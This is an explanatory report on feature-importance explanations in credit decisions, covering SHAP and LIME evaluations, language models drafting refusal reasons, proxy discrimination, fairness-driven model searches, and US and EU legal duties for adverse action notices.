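Even when an explanation describes the model correctly, a reader may draw conclusions it doesn't support. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a neural network trained on six HELOC features. They presented the network as deciding on requests for a higher credit card limit, and showed participants a SHAP chart, an example of changes that would reverse the decision, and a curve of how the output varied with one feature. Participants generally read correctly what each explanation showed, but when asked for something it did not show, they often made up a plausible answer without noticing. Some, for instance, judged a feature's importance from the shape of its curve.

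Giving users more explanations, through a dashboard or a chatbot, did not reliably correct their mistakes. Xuan and colleagues built a chatbot that tells users what the current explanation cannot show and then supplies the missing information. In an online study with 316 people, it significantly improved participants' ability to recognise unsupported conclusions. Adverse action notices usually give less detail than a SHAP chart, and applicants cannot ask them follow-up questions, so applicants probably have to guess more.

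People seem to want advice. In *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, Singh, Dourish and colleagues (2021) asked 54 online participants to play loan officers and rank three explanations in each of 15 cases. One explanation gave only the figure needed for a different decision, such as an income of $42,000. Another added a specific action, and the third added a general kind of action. The explanation with the specific action came first in 49% of the rankings, the one with the general action in 26% and the figure alone in 25%.

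The preference depended on the case. Many participants found the specific advice condescending or impolite when it was to earn more by changing jobs or finding a second one. Singh and colleagues wrote the advice by hand, drawing on financial websites, and the participants were not applicants who had been refused credit. The results therefore show what people would choose to tell a customer, but they don't show whether the customer would benefit.

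Newer studies test other formats, such as explanations that tell applicants which changes would not have altered the decision. In one scenario from *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026), a bank tells a customer that it would have refused her even if she had asked for $1,397 instead of $14,318. A longer version adds that this is because she is 57. The paper reports that people prefer the longer kind. Explanations like these could save applicants from making changes that wouldn't help, which a list of reasons cannot do.

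In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people made loan decisions with different kinds of AI explanation. Those who saw explanations of what would change the outcome tended to understand the interface less well, which is a reason to be cautious about giving staff the format that suits applicants. Neither this study nor the others followed real applicants after a refusal to see whether an explanation helped them get credit.

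### Language models as explainers

A lender could have a language model turn a ranking into readable text. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, tested GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all older than today's leading models, on LendingClub loans with 24 features. When the prompt contained the ranking from SHAP or from a logistic regression, the language models copied it with only one error in 3,000 outputs, a feature name that read "Past 2 Months" instead of "Past 2 Years". That error could easily mislead an applicant, because it changes the period to check for late payments.

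When the prompt gave only the loan's details and the predicted risk, the language models had to choose the four most important features themselves. The table shows the average share of their four choices that matched the SHAP ranking of an XGBoost model. Picking four of the 24 features at random would match 17% on average.

| Language model | No examples | Two worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 21% | 38% |
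| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 20% |

A stronger language model might guess better, but the prompt did not contain enough information to determine the answer, because two credit models can give the same applicant the same risk for different reasons. Supplying the attributions, or letting the language model run the credit model, would fix this. Geng and colleagues asked only for feature names, so they did not test whether a written letter would give the correct direction of each feature's effect or add false claims about causes.

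A stated reason can be accurate and still not help the applicant. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, had 20 language models explain refusals under seven sets of rules, covering access to computer systems and eligibility for US benefits. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and also owned a suitable home, either of which was enough for a refusal. The language model mentioned only the assets. The family could reduce them, apply again and be refused again because of the home.

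Arunkumar V checked whether any change to the features cited in an explanation could reverse the decision. When a refusal had several independent causes, the accuracy of the stated reasons predicted whether such a change existed no better than chance. Of the 17,859 explanations that cited at least one reason in full, 37% left applicants refused whatever changes they made to the cited features. Explanations from the five most advanced models offered a way to approval much more often, in 92% to 99% of refusals with several causes.

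Credit scores usually let a strength offset a weakness, so these rates do not apply to them. But a lender that combines a score with fixed rules, such as no loans soon after a bankruptcy, could produce the same kind of refusal. The lender can check a draft letter by changing the application as the letter implies and rerunning the whole decision.

### Reasons that are not advice

The poor recourse results do not prove that the notices are wrong, since principal reasons are meant to justify a decision. Barocas and colleagues point out that applicants deserve to know what counted most against them, whether or not they can change it. Suppose a bankruptcy is the main cause of a refusal, but the applicant could still get approval by halving their card balances. A notice that mentioned only the balances would give good advice but mislead the applicant about why they were refused. Barocas and colleagues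 warn that explanations designed around easy changes could even conceal a decision that depended largely on race.

This is a convincing defence of notices that list reasons the applicant cannot change. It does not excuse an inaccurate account, such as one that omits two features because their joint effect was split between them. It also does not justify lenders presenting the reasons as steps towards approval.

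A lender could give its reasons and its advice separately in the same letter. It would list the homeowner's 72% credit utilisation, five recent inquiries and late payment 18 months ago as the reasons, so that the homeowner could check the figures. It would then advise the homeowner to bring utilisation below 30%, or to wait just over six months without applying for credit elsewhere. The lender would find these options by running the model on realistic actions.

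That advice holds only while the lender keeps the same model and cut-off. Barocas and colleagues discuss a proposal that the law should treat such advice as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the recommended changes gets the loan even if the model has since changed. The lender would then bear the risk that the economy worsens while the applicant follows the advice. A lender unwilling to take that risk could at least put an expiry date on the advice.

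## Importance rankings and discrimination in lending

US law generally bars lenders from using race or sex in a credit model, so neither should appear in a ranking of the model's features. Their absence shows only that they are not inputs to the model. Other features can be proxies, which carry information about a protected trait. An address is the familiar example, because neighbourhoods differ in racial make-up, but an ordinary credit file can contain many weaker proxies.

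A model can also serve one group worse because it has less data about them. *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a policy report from the US nonprofit FinRegLab, states that almost 30% of Black and Hispanic adults lack enough credit history for the most widely used scores, compared with about 16% of White and Asian American adults. A lender may refuse people without a score because it cannot assess them, and no ranking of the model's features would show this.

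### Twenty weak proxies

Suppose a model has 23 features, and applicants belong to two groups of equal size, A and B. Within each group, every feature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to the others. The model computes

log-odds of default = constant + 1.0 × utilisation + 0.8 × late payments + 0.4 × inquiries + 0.1 × (sum of 20 minor features)

The groups have the same averages on the three main features. On each minor feature, group B's average is half a standard deviation higher.

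| Feature | Global SHAP importance | Contribution to the gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | 0.80 | 0 |
| Late payments | 0.64 | 0 |
| Inquiries | 0.32 | 0 |
| Each minor feature | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| All 20 minor features as one block | 0.56 | 1.00 |

The last column uses this formula:

contribution of feature j to the gap = average SHAP value of j in group B − average SHAP value of j in group A

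If both groups are compared with the same reference applicants, these contributions add up to the gap in average log-odds, which is 1. The log-odds have a standard deviation of √2 (about 1.41) within each group, so group B is 0.71 standard deviations riskier on average. A cut-off that approves 70% of group A approves only 43% of group B. The adverse impact ratio, which is the disadvantaged group's approval rate divided by the other group's, is 0.61.

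The three highest-ranked features contribute nothing to this gap. A report that listed only features with an importance above 0.1 would omit the gap's entire source. A highly ranked feature can even narrow the gap. If group B's average utilisation were 0.2 lower than group A's, utilisation would narrow the gap by 0.2 and still rank first for importance.

Checking the minor features one at a time would not reveal much either. Each has a correlation of only 0.24 with group membership. Someone guessing an applicant's group from one minor feature would be right 60% of the time, but from all 20 they would be right 87% of the time. Removing one minor feature, and resetting the cut-off to keep group A's approval rate at 70%, would raise group B's from 43% to 44%. Putting strongly correlated features into blocks solves several other problems with rankings, but it would not help here because any two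 minor features have a correlation of only about 0.06.

The gap alone does not prove unlawful discrimination, because the minor features may help predict default. A lender also needs to know whether another model would predict about as well with a smaller gap.

### The FinRegLab and Stanford tests

In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), Blattner and Spiess of Stanford's business school worked with a nonprofit to test commercial and open-source explanation tools on US credit records. At the time, they knew of no other independent public evaluation of such tools for US lending rules.

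The data came from one of the three nationwide credit bureaus and covered just over 600,000 people who applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. Applicants counted as defaulting if they had a serious card delinquency, a charge-off (a debt the lender writes off as a loss) or a bankruptcy within 24 months of opening the card. About 15% of those with a known outcome defaulted. Many records had no outcome because lenders had refused the applicant. The team compared Black and Hispanic applicants, about a fifth of the test data, with non-Hispanic White applicants. The bureau did not record race, so the team inferred it from names and locations. This inference misclassifies some people, so the measured gaps are estimates.

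Blattner and Spiess trained four models, and the participating companies added others. The ratios below use a separate cut-off for each model, set so that the predicted default rate among approved applicants was 5%.

| Model | Features | AUC | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 | 0.66 |
| Small neural network | 44 | 0.802 | 0.68 |
| XGBoost | 652 | 0.871 | 0.73 |
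| Larger neural network | 652 | 0.860 | 0.81 |

Lenders often treat a ratio of 0.8 as a benchmark, and only the larger neural network reached it. The two larger models were more accurate and had smaller gaps, so complexity did not widen the gaps in these data. But the simple models poorly represent the ones lenders use, which lenders have refined through years of fairness reviews.

### Checking the reasons for refusals

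Blattner and Spiess took 3,000 applicants whom the XGBoost model gave more than a 10% chance of default and treated them as refused. Each tool listed four features that counted against each applicant. Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers used two indirect checks.

One check looked for other applicants with nearly the same values on the four features. If those features explain the refusal, the model should refuse most of these neighbours too. The other check improved the four features and counted how many of the 3,000 the model would then approve. The table shows averages across tools. Good reasons give low figures in the neighbour columns and high figures in the other two.

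| Source of the four features | Neighbours approved, larger models | Neighbours approved, logistic regression | Approved after changes, larger models | Approved after changes, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest increases in risk | 4% | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Random choice | 33% | 27% | 2% | 2% |

On the larger models, LIME was only slightly better than a random choice. It did much better on the logistic regression, as expected of a method that fits a straight line. Like the test by Rawal and colleagues, the neighbour check can pass a correlated feature that the model ignores, so the team also changed the features most closely correlated with the named ones. On the larger models, changing the features named by SHAP always lowered the predicted risk more than changing the correlated ones did. Changing the features named by LIME did so in only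 56% of comparisons.

Some tools ranked SHAP values by absolute size, and these tools did worse on the larger models. A list ranked this way can include features that helped the applicant, which are not reasons for a refusal.

Changing the four features identified by even the best tool led to approval for only 15% of applicants on the larger models. These models use 652 features, so four of them usually account for a small part of the score. The companies also suggested changes that might lead to approval within a year. For about a third of applicants, those changes involved none of the features that the same company had listed as reasons for denial.

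### How far the tools agreed

Two tools that each picked the four features with the largest increases in SHAP agreed on an average of 2.4 features for the logistic regression and 1.8 for the larger models. Two LIME tools agreed on an average of 1.1 features for the logistic regression and 0.3 for the larger models.

Blattner and Spiess's figures for refusals only partly support their conclusion that most disagreement among the accurate tools disappears once related features count as the same. Sorting the features into 14 types, such as credit limit or severe delinquency, raised the SHAP tools' agreement on the larger models from 1.8 to 2.3. Agreement reached 3.1 only with four very broad categories based on the type of loan, and much of that agreement could be chance. Two lenders using the same model with different but accurate tools could therefore give an applicant noticeably different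 reasons for a refusal.

### Did changing the named features reduce the gap?

In a separate task, 11 tools each listed the ten features that contributed most to the gap between groups. Most combined a feature's importance to the model with its link to race. Some used the difference in average SHAP values described above.

To check the lists, the team resampled applicants until a listed feature had the same distribution in both groups, then reapplied the unchanged model. With XGBoost, this raised the adverse impact ratio by an average of 0.12, compared with 0.04 for a random feature. Equalising the top three features raised it by 0.24, compared with 0.10 for random features. Features chosen by the tools that used SHAP outperformed random features in 98% of the single-feature comparisons. Those chosen by three tools that did not consider a feature's importance to the model did so in only 19%.

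Resampling both groups to have the same number of bankruptcies also brings them closer on missed payments and debt, so it changes more than the named feature. When the team instead changed only the ten named features, in the direction meant to help minority applicants, the results were much weaker. For XGBoost, the gap in average predicted risk fell from 0.57 to 0.51 standard deviations, but the adverse impact ratio worsened from 0.63 to 0.51. Only 4% of the lists improved the ratio. One likely reason is that the same feature can raise the predicted risk for some applicants and lower it for others, so no single direction helps everyone.

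The lists therefore identified real differences between the groups of applicants, but they did not tell a lender which feature to adjust.

### Deleting features or searching for a better model

The companies next proposed models with smaller gaps. Two suggested deleting the features most responsible for the gaps. For XGBoost, one of these proposals reduced the gap but made the model much less accurate, and the other reduced accuracy without reducing the gap. A third proposal, which gave some training records more weight, changed almost nothing.

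Three automated searches did better. One of them added the gap to the quantity that training minimises:

training objective = prediction error + λ × gap between groups

Training with different values of λ produces models ranging from the most accurate to the most equal. Another search covered many combinations of features and settings without using race, so that a separate team could compare the resulting gaps.

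At a cut-off of 20% predicted risk, the starting models approved about 56% of minority applicants and 78% of other applicants. The alternatives with the smallest gaps raised approvals by 10, 11 and 20 percentage points for minority applicants and by 2, 0 and 8 points for other applicants. But raising the adverse impact ratio by about 0.10 typically lowered the AUC, a measure of accuracy, by about 0.025. That is ten times the loss when Schwartz and colleagues cut their readable LendingClub model from 87 features to 20. The rate of mistaken approvals among minority applicants also rose by 7, 8 and 16 points, and a loan that someone cannot repay harms the borrower as well as the lender.

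The improvements largely held on new data in which 28% of applicants belonged to the minority group. This is good evidence that a search can achieve more than deleting features, but the comparison somewhat favored the search. The bureau had hidden the names of some features, so the companies could not use their knowledge of lending to decide which ones to drop. The applications are also from 2011 and 2012, and the tools are several years old.

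### Choosing features by their effect on the gap

J.P. Morgan researchers Sharma, Lecue and colleagues (2023), in *REFRESH*, combine the two approaches by using SHAP to choose which features a search should try. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Train a model on all the features and calculate SHAP values.
2. Put strongly correlated features into groups.
3. For each group, subtract its SHAP values from every applicant's output, to estimate what a model without that group would predict.
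4. Calculate the gap from these estimates, and rank the groups by how much removing each one should reduce it.
5. Starting from the lender's existing features, remove some that should widen the gap, add unused ones that should narrow it, and train new models.

Grouping features matters in the third step because correlated features can replace one another when the lender retrains the model. In tests, estimates for whole groups were fairly close to the accuracy of retrained models, but estimates for single features were too pessimistic.

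In the example with 20 minor features, the procedure would leave each one in its own group because they are so weakly correlated. It would still find them, since it ranks groups by their effect on the gap and can remove dozens of features.

Sharma and colleagues tested the method on 307,511 Home Credit records, starting from 184 of 466 features and training 121 alternatives. Several had smaller gaps but lower AUCs, and one was slightly better on both measures, with more features than the original. Their tables give a gap of about 0.27 for some models and 0.0267 for the best. The smaller figure is probably a misprint for 0.267, because it would be a tenfold reduction and they write that the improvement may appear marginal. If so, the search lowered the gap by less than 0.01 and the AUC by about 0.008.

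### When to stop searching

A lender can also leave the features alone and retrain with different random seeds, since equally accurate models can have different gaps. Critics object that such a search has no natural end. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, answer with a stopping rule. The lender sets the cost c of training one more model and the value b of reducing the gap by one unit. It stops when

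b × expected reduction in the gap from one more model ≤ c

The lender cannot know this expected reduction, so the method calculates an upper limit that holds with high probability. It also allows for luck in the test data, because the model with the smallest measured gap out of many usually looks better than it is.

In tests on public credit and housing data, the gain from each extra model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases it was tiny after fewer than ten. When a lender should stop depends on the cost of training a model and the value it places on reducing the gap. If a model costs $100 to train and the lender values a one-point reduction at $50,000, it should continue until the expected gain falls below 0.002 points. A lender that puts a low value on equal treatment will stop sooner, so a supervisor should check the value it chose as well as the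 calculation.

The rule covers only the training procedure the lender chose. Sixty versions of a model with the same 20 proxies may all have large gaps, and a certificate that a 61st would not help does not apply to other features or types of model. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) likewise treats the choice among families of models as part of the search, and uses mortgage lending as its case study.

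### Explanations that are worse for some groups

An explanation method can be accurate on average but less accurate for a small group. If LIME's simple model matches the black box for 95% of the majority and 70% of a minority that makes up a fifth of applicants, it still matches for 90% of all applicants.

Several studies have found that explanations match the model more closely for some groups than for others. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) measured this for LIME and found that the difference in the explanations' accuracy between protected groups ranged from 0.3% to 20.6%. The difference was larger when the explanations used fewer features, which is a concern for adverse action notices because they usually give no more than four reasons.

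*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) compared six explanation methods on three datasets and also looked at stability. Differences between groups were more likely with complex models, and SHAP was among the methods more likely to show them. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, describes a healthcare study in which SHAP and LIME explanations were less faithful and stable for minority patients, which the study attributed to the small number of these patients in the training data. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) argues that earlier work concentrated on the explanations themselves, and investigates why the quality of LIME's explanations differs between groups.

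This evidence comes mainly from public datasets and healthcare, so it does not show how large the differences are in lending. A lender can measure them by running its usual faithfulness and stability checks separately for each group, if each group has enough people for a meaningful comparison.

Accurate explanations can still hide a gap between groups if the reference applicants come from the same group as the applicant. In the example with 20 minor features, those features contribute a total of 0.5 for an average member of group B when the reference is all applicants, but zero when it is group B alone. Developers can also build a model so that standard explanations do not reveal its use of a protected trait.

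### What a lender can learn from a ranking

The HELOC data cannot settle any of these questions. They do not include protected traits or real refusals, or names or addresses from which to infer race. With only 23 features, they are also a poor test of whether hundreds of weak proxies combine into a strong one.

Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about what US lenders do. Everyone they interviewed at an institution covered by fair-lending law described a dedicated fair-lending team. These teams typically check whether each feature has a sensible connection with creditworthiness and whether it correlates strongly with a protected trait. Some keep a red list of forbidden features, a yellow list of features that need further analysis and a green list of acceptable ones. Models with the greatest effect on consumers,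 such as those that decide applications, are also tested for disparate impact, a practice that predates the CFPB's 2026 rule change.

A ranking is useful for the feature review. If a feature with no obvious link to repayment ranks high, someone should find out why before the lender uses the model. Ranking features by their contribution to the gap is more useful, because it can draw attention to a feature that matters little to the overall score. But someone reviewing features individually could approve all 20 minor features in the example, each with a correlation of 0.24. The lender has to compare the two groups' approval rates under the whole model to find that gap, and this doesn't require a ranking.

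## Legal duties and supervision of lenders

In the United States, the lender is responsible for the reasons in an adverse action notice. It remains responsible when it uses another company's model, according to a law firm's note on JD Supra. The same presumably applies when it uses another company's ranking software. The applicant sees only the notice. To find out whether a reason is wrong, someone outside the lender needs a legal standard for judging it and access to the records behind it.

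### Specific and actual reasons

Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, and the official commentary requires these to be the actual reasons. The CFPB's example is a scoring system that uses the age of the applicant's car. If this was a principal reason for the refusal, the notice must list "age of automobile" rather than a reason that sounds more sensible, even if the applicant can't see what a car has to do with repaying a loan.

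The reasons must also come from the stage at which the application failed. If the homeowner passes the credit-scoring stage but a loan officer refuses the application after reading the file, the notice must give the factors the officer reviewed, even if the model also scored some of them. A SHAP ranking would be the wrong source for these reasons, even if it described the model accurately. If the score falls between the ranges for approval and refusal and the officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both stages. If the lender has a fixed rule of refusing everyone with a bankruptcy, the notice must name the bankruptcy.

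A local ranking can therefore supply the reasons for a refusal if it describes the stage that caused the refusal and leaves out features that helped the applicant, but a global ranking cannot. The lender also has to turn the ranking into words precise enough to name the actual reason, which is harder if the ranking groups features into blocks.

### The two withdrawn circulars

The CFPB once gave lenders more direct guidance on complex models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). As Mondaq summarises it, the notice duty still applied when a lender used a complex algorithm, and lenders had to give specific and accurate reasons even for a black-box model. A lender could not defend itself by saying that it did not understand its own model. A footnote warned that explanations made after the fact, with methods like LIME and SHAP, only approximate a model, and that lenders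 using them must be able to confirm their accuracy, which may be impossible for some models.

In September 2023 the CFPB (2023) said that lenders using AI could not rely on the checklist of reasons on its sample forms when none of the listed reasons was accurate or specific enough. For example, if a model rejected an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be inadequate. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

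Neither circular is in force, because the CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). They were among 67 documents the bureau withdrew that day, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), which also explains how borrowers' lawyers can still use them in court. A judge may find their reasoning persuasive but does not have to follow it.

The circulars interpreted an existing duty, so their withdrawal left that duty in place. Regulation B still requires specific reasons, and the commentary still requires accurate ones, with no exception for complex models. The withdrawal removed the explicit warning that lenders must be able to check an approximation, but a lender that can't check its rankings still has no good way to show that its notices are accurate.

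### When a stated reason is wrong

An applicant who receives a false reason can sue for any actual losses and, in an individual case, up to $10,000 in punitive damages. The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, raised the time limit for suing from two years to five, according to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011). The CFPB can enforce ECOA against banks and credit unions with more than $10 billion in assets, according to the same document. Other agencies cover smaller ones.

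Regulation B excuses a mistake in a notice if it was an inadvertent error, meaning a mechanical, electronic or clerical error that the lender did not intend and had reasonable procedures to prevent. The lender must correct the notice as soon as possible after discovering the mistake. A computer fault that put one applicant's reasons in another's letter would probably qualify. A lender that used LIME with settings it had never tested would have a weaker case, because the software would have worked as the lender had set it up.

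Some people apply to several lenders at once, for example through a comparison website. The website may send one notice for all the lenders, but if it gives reasons, it must make clear which belong to which lender. A lender is not liable for the website's mistakes if the lender supplied accurate information on time and has reasonable procedures to prevent such mistakes. This protection would not cover a lender whose own software picked the wrong reasons.

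Regulators have acted over false or inaccurate reasons:

- **Citibank, 2023.** The CFPB found that the bank had singled out credit card applicants whose surnames suggested Armenian descent, and that employees gave false reasons to the people they refused. The bank agreed to pay $25.9 million.
- **LendUp, 2021.** The CFPB sued this online lender, alleging among other things that its notices gave inaccurate reasons for refusals. The settlement ended its lending.
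- **Earnest, 2025.** The student lender agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million over its use of an automated underwriting model and other practices. The state's allegations included inaccurate adverse action notices.

These cases show that lenders can face consequences for giving inaccurate reasons. They provide little evidence about rankings, because none of them depended on whether SHAP or a similar method had described a model correctly. In the Citibank case, people knew the real reason and hid it. A lender using a black-box model could send false reasons for years without knowing it, and applicants would have little cause to suspect it.

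### Disparate impact after July 2026

A CFPB rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July changes Regulation B but does not affect the duty to give reasons. According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the rule removes the "effects test" for disparate impact (when a lender's policy harms one group more than another), narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

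Regulation B had included the effects test since 1977. The NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* traces its removal to an April 2025 executive order that told federal agencies to stop using disparate impact. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the CFPB received roughly 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it as written. Deliberate discrimination remains illegal, including choosing a feature because it stands in for race.

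The CFPB now reads ECOA as not allowing disparate impact claims. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, it is unclear whether courts will agree. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so a borrower could still ask a court to read ECOA as the CFPB did until this year.

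The Fair Housing Act also bans discrimination in loans secured by residential property, including HELOCs, whatever the borrower spends the money on. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the act allows disparate impact claims. The CFPB's rule concerns a different statute and cannot overturn that ruling. Unlike ECOA, the Fair Housing Act does not cover ordinary credit cards or ban discrimination by age or marital status.

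The 2015 ruling also requires the borrower to identify the policy that causes a gap between groups, not just show that the gap exists. Attributing the gap to features could help, but in the example with 20 minor features, none would stand out. The borrower might have to challenge the combination of features, or show that another model would serve the lender's purpose with a smaller gap.

Federal examiners are unlikely to raise disparate impact themselves. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop examining for it and not to request or follow up on material about it, according to FindKnowDo's *OCC Drops "Disparate Impact" Oversight*. The Fair Housing Act still applies to those banks, but borrowers, fair-housing groups and states will have to do more to enforce it.

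### What bank supervisors look at

Supervisors also care whether a bank understands its models, because a bad model can lose the bank money. The main US text on this is now the interagency guidance of 17 April 2026, which replaces guidance from 2011. The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new guidance as covering how banks develop, validate, monitor and govern their models. The bulletin also withdraws the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

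The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. A boosted-tree credit score clearly fits this definition. SHAP arguably does too, since it uses a theory of fair division to turn an applicant's data into numbers. A bank would therefore have good grounds to validate its explanation software as a separate model. A fixed rule that refuses everyone with a recent bankruptcy falls outside the definition. The guidance also excludes generative AI, such as a language model that drafts the letters.

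According to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*, banks should generally validate a model before first using it. They should also validate and monitor models they buy, and document any changes they make to them. These steps would help an outsider check a lender's stated reason for a credit decision, but the guidance sets no enforceable standards. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank just for departing from it. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* notes that they can still criticise a bank if weak risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. A false adverse action notice breaks the law, so an examiner who finds one can still ask how the bank validated the explanation.

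Better Markets (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected to the exclusion of generative AI. It described a growing accountability gap, with oversight shrinking most quickly in the areas where banks were adopting AI the fastest. According to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), the OCC's own spring report had listed lack of explainability among the challenges of advanced AI.

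On 4 November the OCC issued a further framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), to help examiners evaluate banks' use of AI in their ordinary business. The title is misleading because "super intelligence" is the OCC's expanded term for AI, according to EconoTimes' *OCC Issues Framework on Banks' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This framework does cover AI agents, according to AiSeek's *OCC releases supervisory framework for bank use of Super Intelligence* (2026), but it also sets no enforceable requirements.

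Better Markets responded that the framework leaves borrowers unprotected. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group said the framework fails to address the risk that a model will reject creditworthy people without a clear reason, lets banks decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending, and does not make boards and senior managers ultimately responsible for AI risks. In a report the week before, the group had called for a guaranteed explanation of every unfavourable credit decision made with AI and for independent audits of lending models.

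Regulation B already partly meets the demand for explanations, since it entitles every refused applicant to reasons. Requiring audits would add more to the existing rules. If the examiners' framework doesn't include checking whether the reasons match the model, the accuracy of notices depends on lenders' own checks and on applicants who cannot see the model.

PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a related warning from the Federal Reserve in November that rent and employment records used to assess applicants can serve as proxies for unfair lending. The warning is not a new rule, but the article draws attention to a practical consequence for notices. An applicant's rights after a refusal based on rental history depend on how the lender got the record. If it came in a consumer report, the lender must identify the company that supplied the report,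 so that the applicant knows where to dispute an error. A SHAP ranking with "rental history" at the top doesn't show the source, so the lender has to record that separately.

### Colorado's amended law

Colorado's amended AI law will require lenders to disclose more from 1 January 2027. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), banks will have to clearly disclose that they use AI in decisions affecting customers, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct mistakes.

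A ranking would not meet the second duty, because any cut-off leaves out some of the data. The full list would help applicants find errors in their files, such as a missing identity-theft marker. But a list of 652 values, as in the larger models that Blattner and Spiess tested, would not show which mattered. Applicants would need both the data and the reasons, ideally with the values behind the main reasons listed first.

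### The European Union

European law puts some of the responsibility on credit bureaus as well. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. It also gives people subject to such decisions the right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union applied the EU's rules on automated decisions to SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the bureau how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the features and their weights secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned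 that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the bureau would owe no explanation and the lender would have to explain a score it had not calculated.

On 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice clarified what a credit bureau must explain, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither the formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result could be enough.

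A bare ranking would probably not satisfy the European duty. "Utilisation, inquiries, late payment" gives the order of three features but does not show how the bureau used them or what difference another value would have made. An attribution compared with a reference applicant does not establish that difference either, as the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues shows. The bureau would do better to rerun the model on changed data and explain, for example, that the homeowner would have been approved with utilisation below 30%. In this respect the European duty is closer to advice than the American one, which does not require a lender to describe how a factor counted.

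The Court also ruled that a company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court if it believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. The authority or court then weighs the competing interests. Countries cannot give trade secrets a blanket exemption from disclosure.

A revised EU directive on consumer credit adds a right for consumer loans without a mortgage, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. If a lender uses automated processing to assess an application, the consumer can ask for a person to explain the assessment and its logic, hear the consumer's view and review the decision. An employee who has only a feature importance ranking would struggle to review the decision, because that requires being able to find that it was wrong.

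The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Developers must document these systems and design them to log events automatically and allow human oversight. Lenders must keep the logs that are under their control, and people refused credit can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A good local ranking could provide the main elements but would not show the system's role, for example whether an employee ever looked at the application.

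The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves that date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, so lenders most likely have until then. The two court rulings already apply because they interpret the GDPR.

### Records for checking a reason

Whichever law applies, an outsider can only check a reason if the lender has kept enough to repeat the calculation. The necessary records go well beyond the letter and the score:

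| Record | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| The applicant's data as the model received them, with sources and codes for missing values | Whether the refusal rests on an error in the file |
| The model version, data preparation, cut-off, fixed rules and any decision by an employee | Whether the same application leads to the same refusal, and at which stage |
| The reference applicants' data and the rule for choosing them | Whether the lender compared everyone in the same way |
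| The explanation method, software version, feature blocks, rule for absent features, output scale, number of samples and seed | Whether the same attribution comes out again |
| The contribution of every feature, and the rule that turns features into sentences | Whether the notice left out a larger reason or worded one wrongly |
| Stability tests on the deployed model | Whether the reasons depend on chance |

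The supervisor can carry out the checks in the same order, first confirming the data, then running the stored model and comparing the score, then recalculating the attribution, and finally comparing the largest contributions with the letter. A mismatch at any step shows where the error arose.

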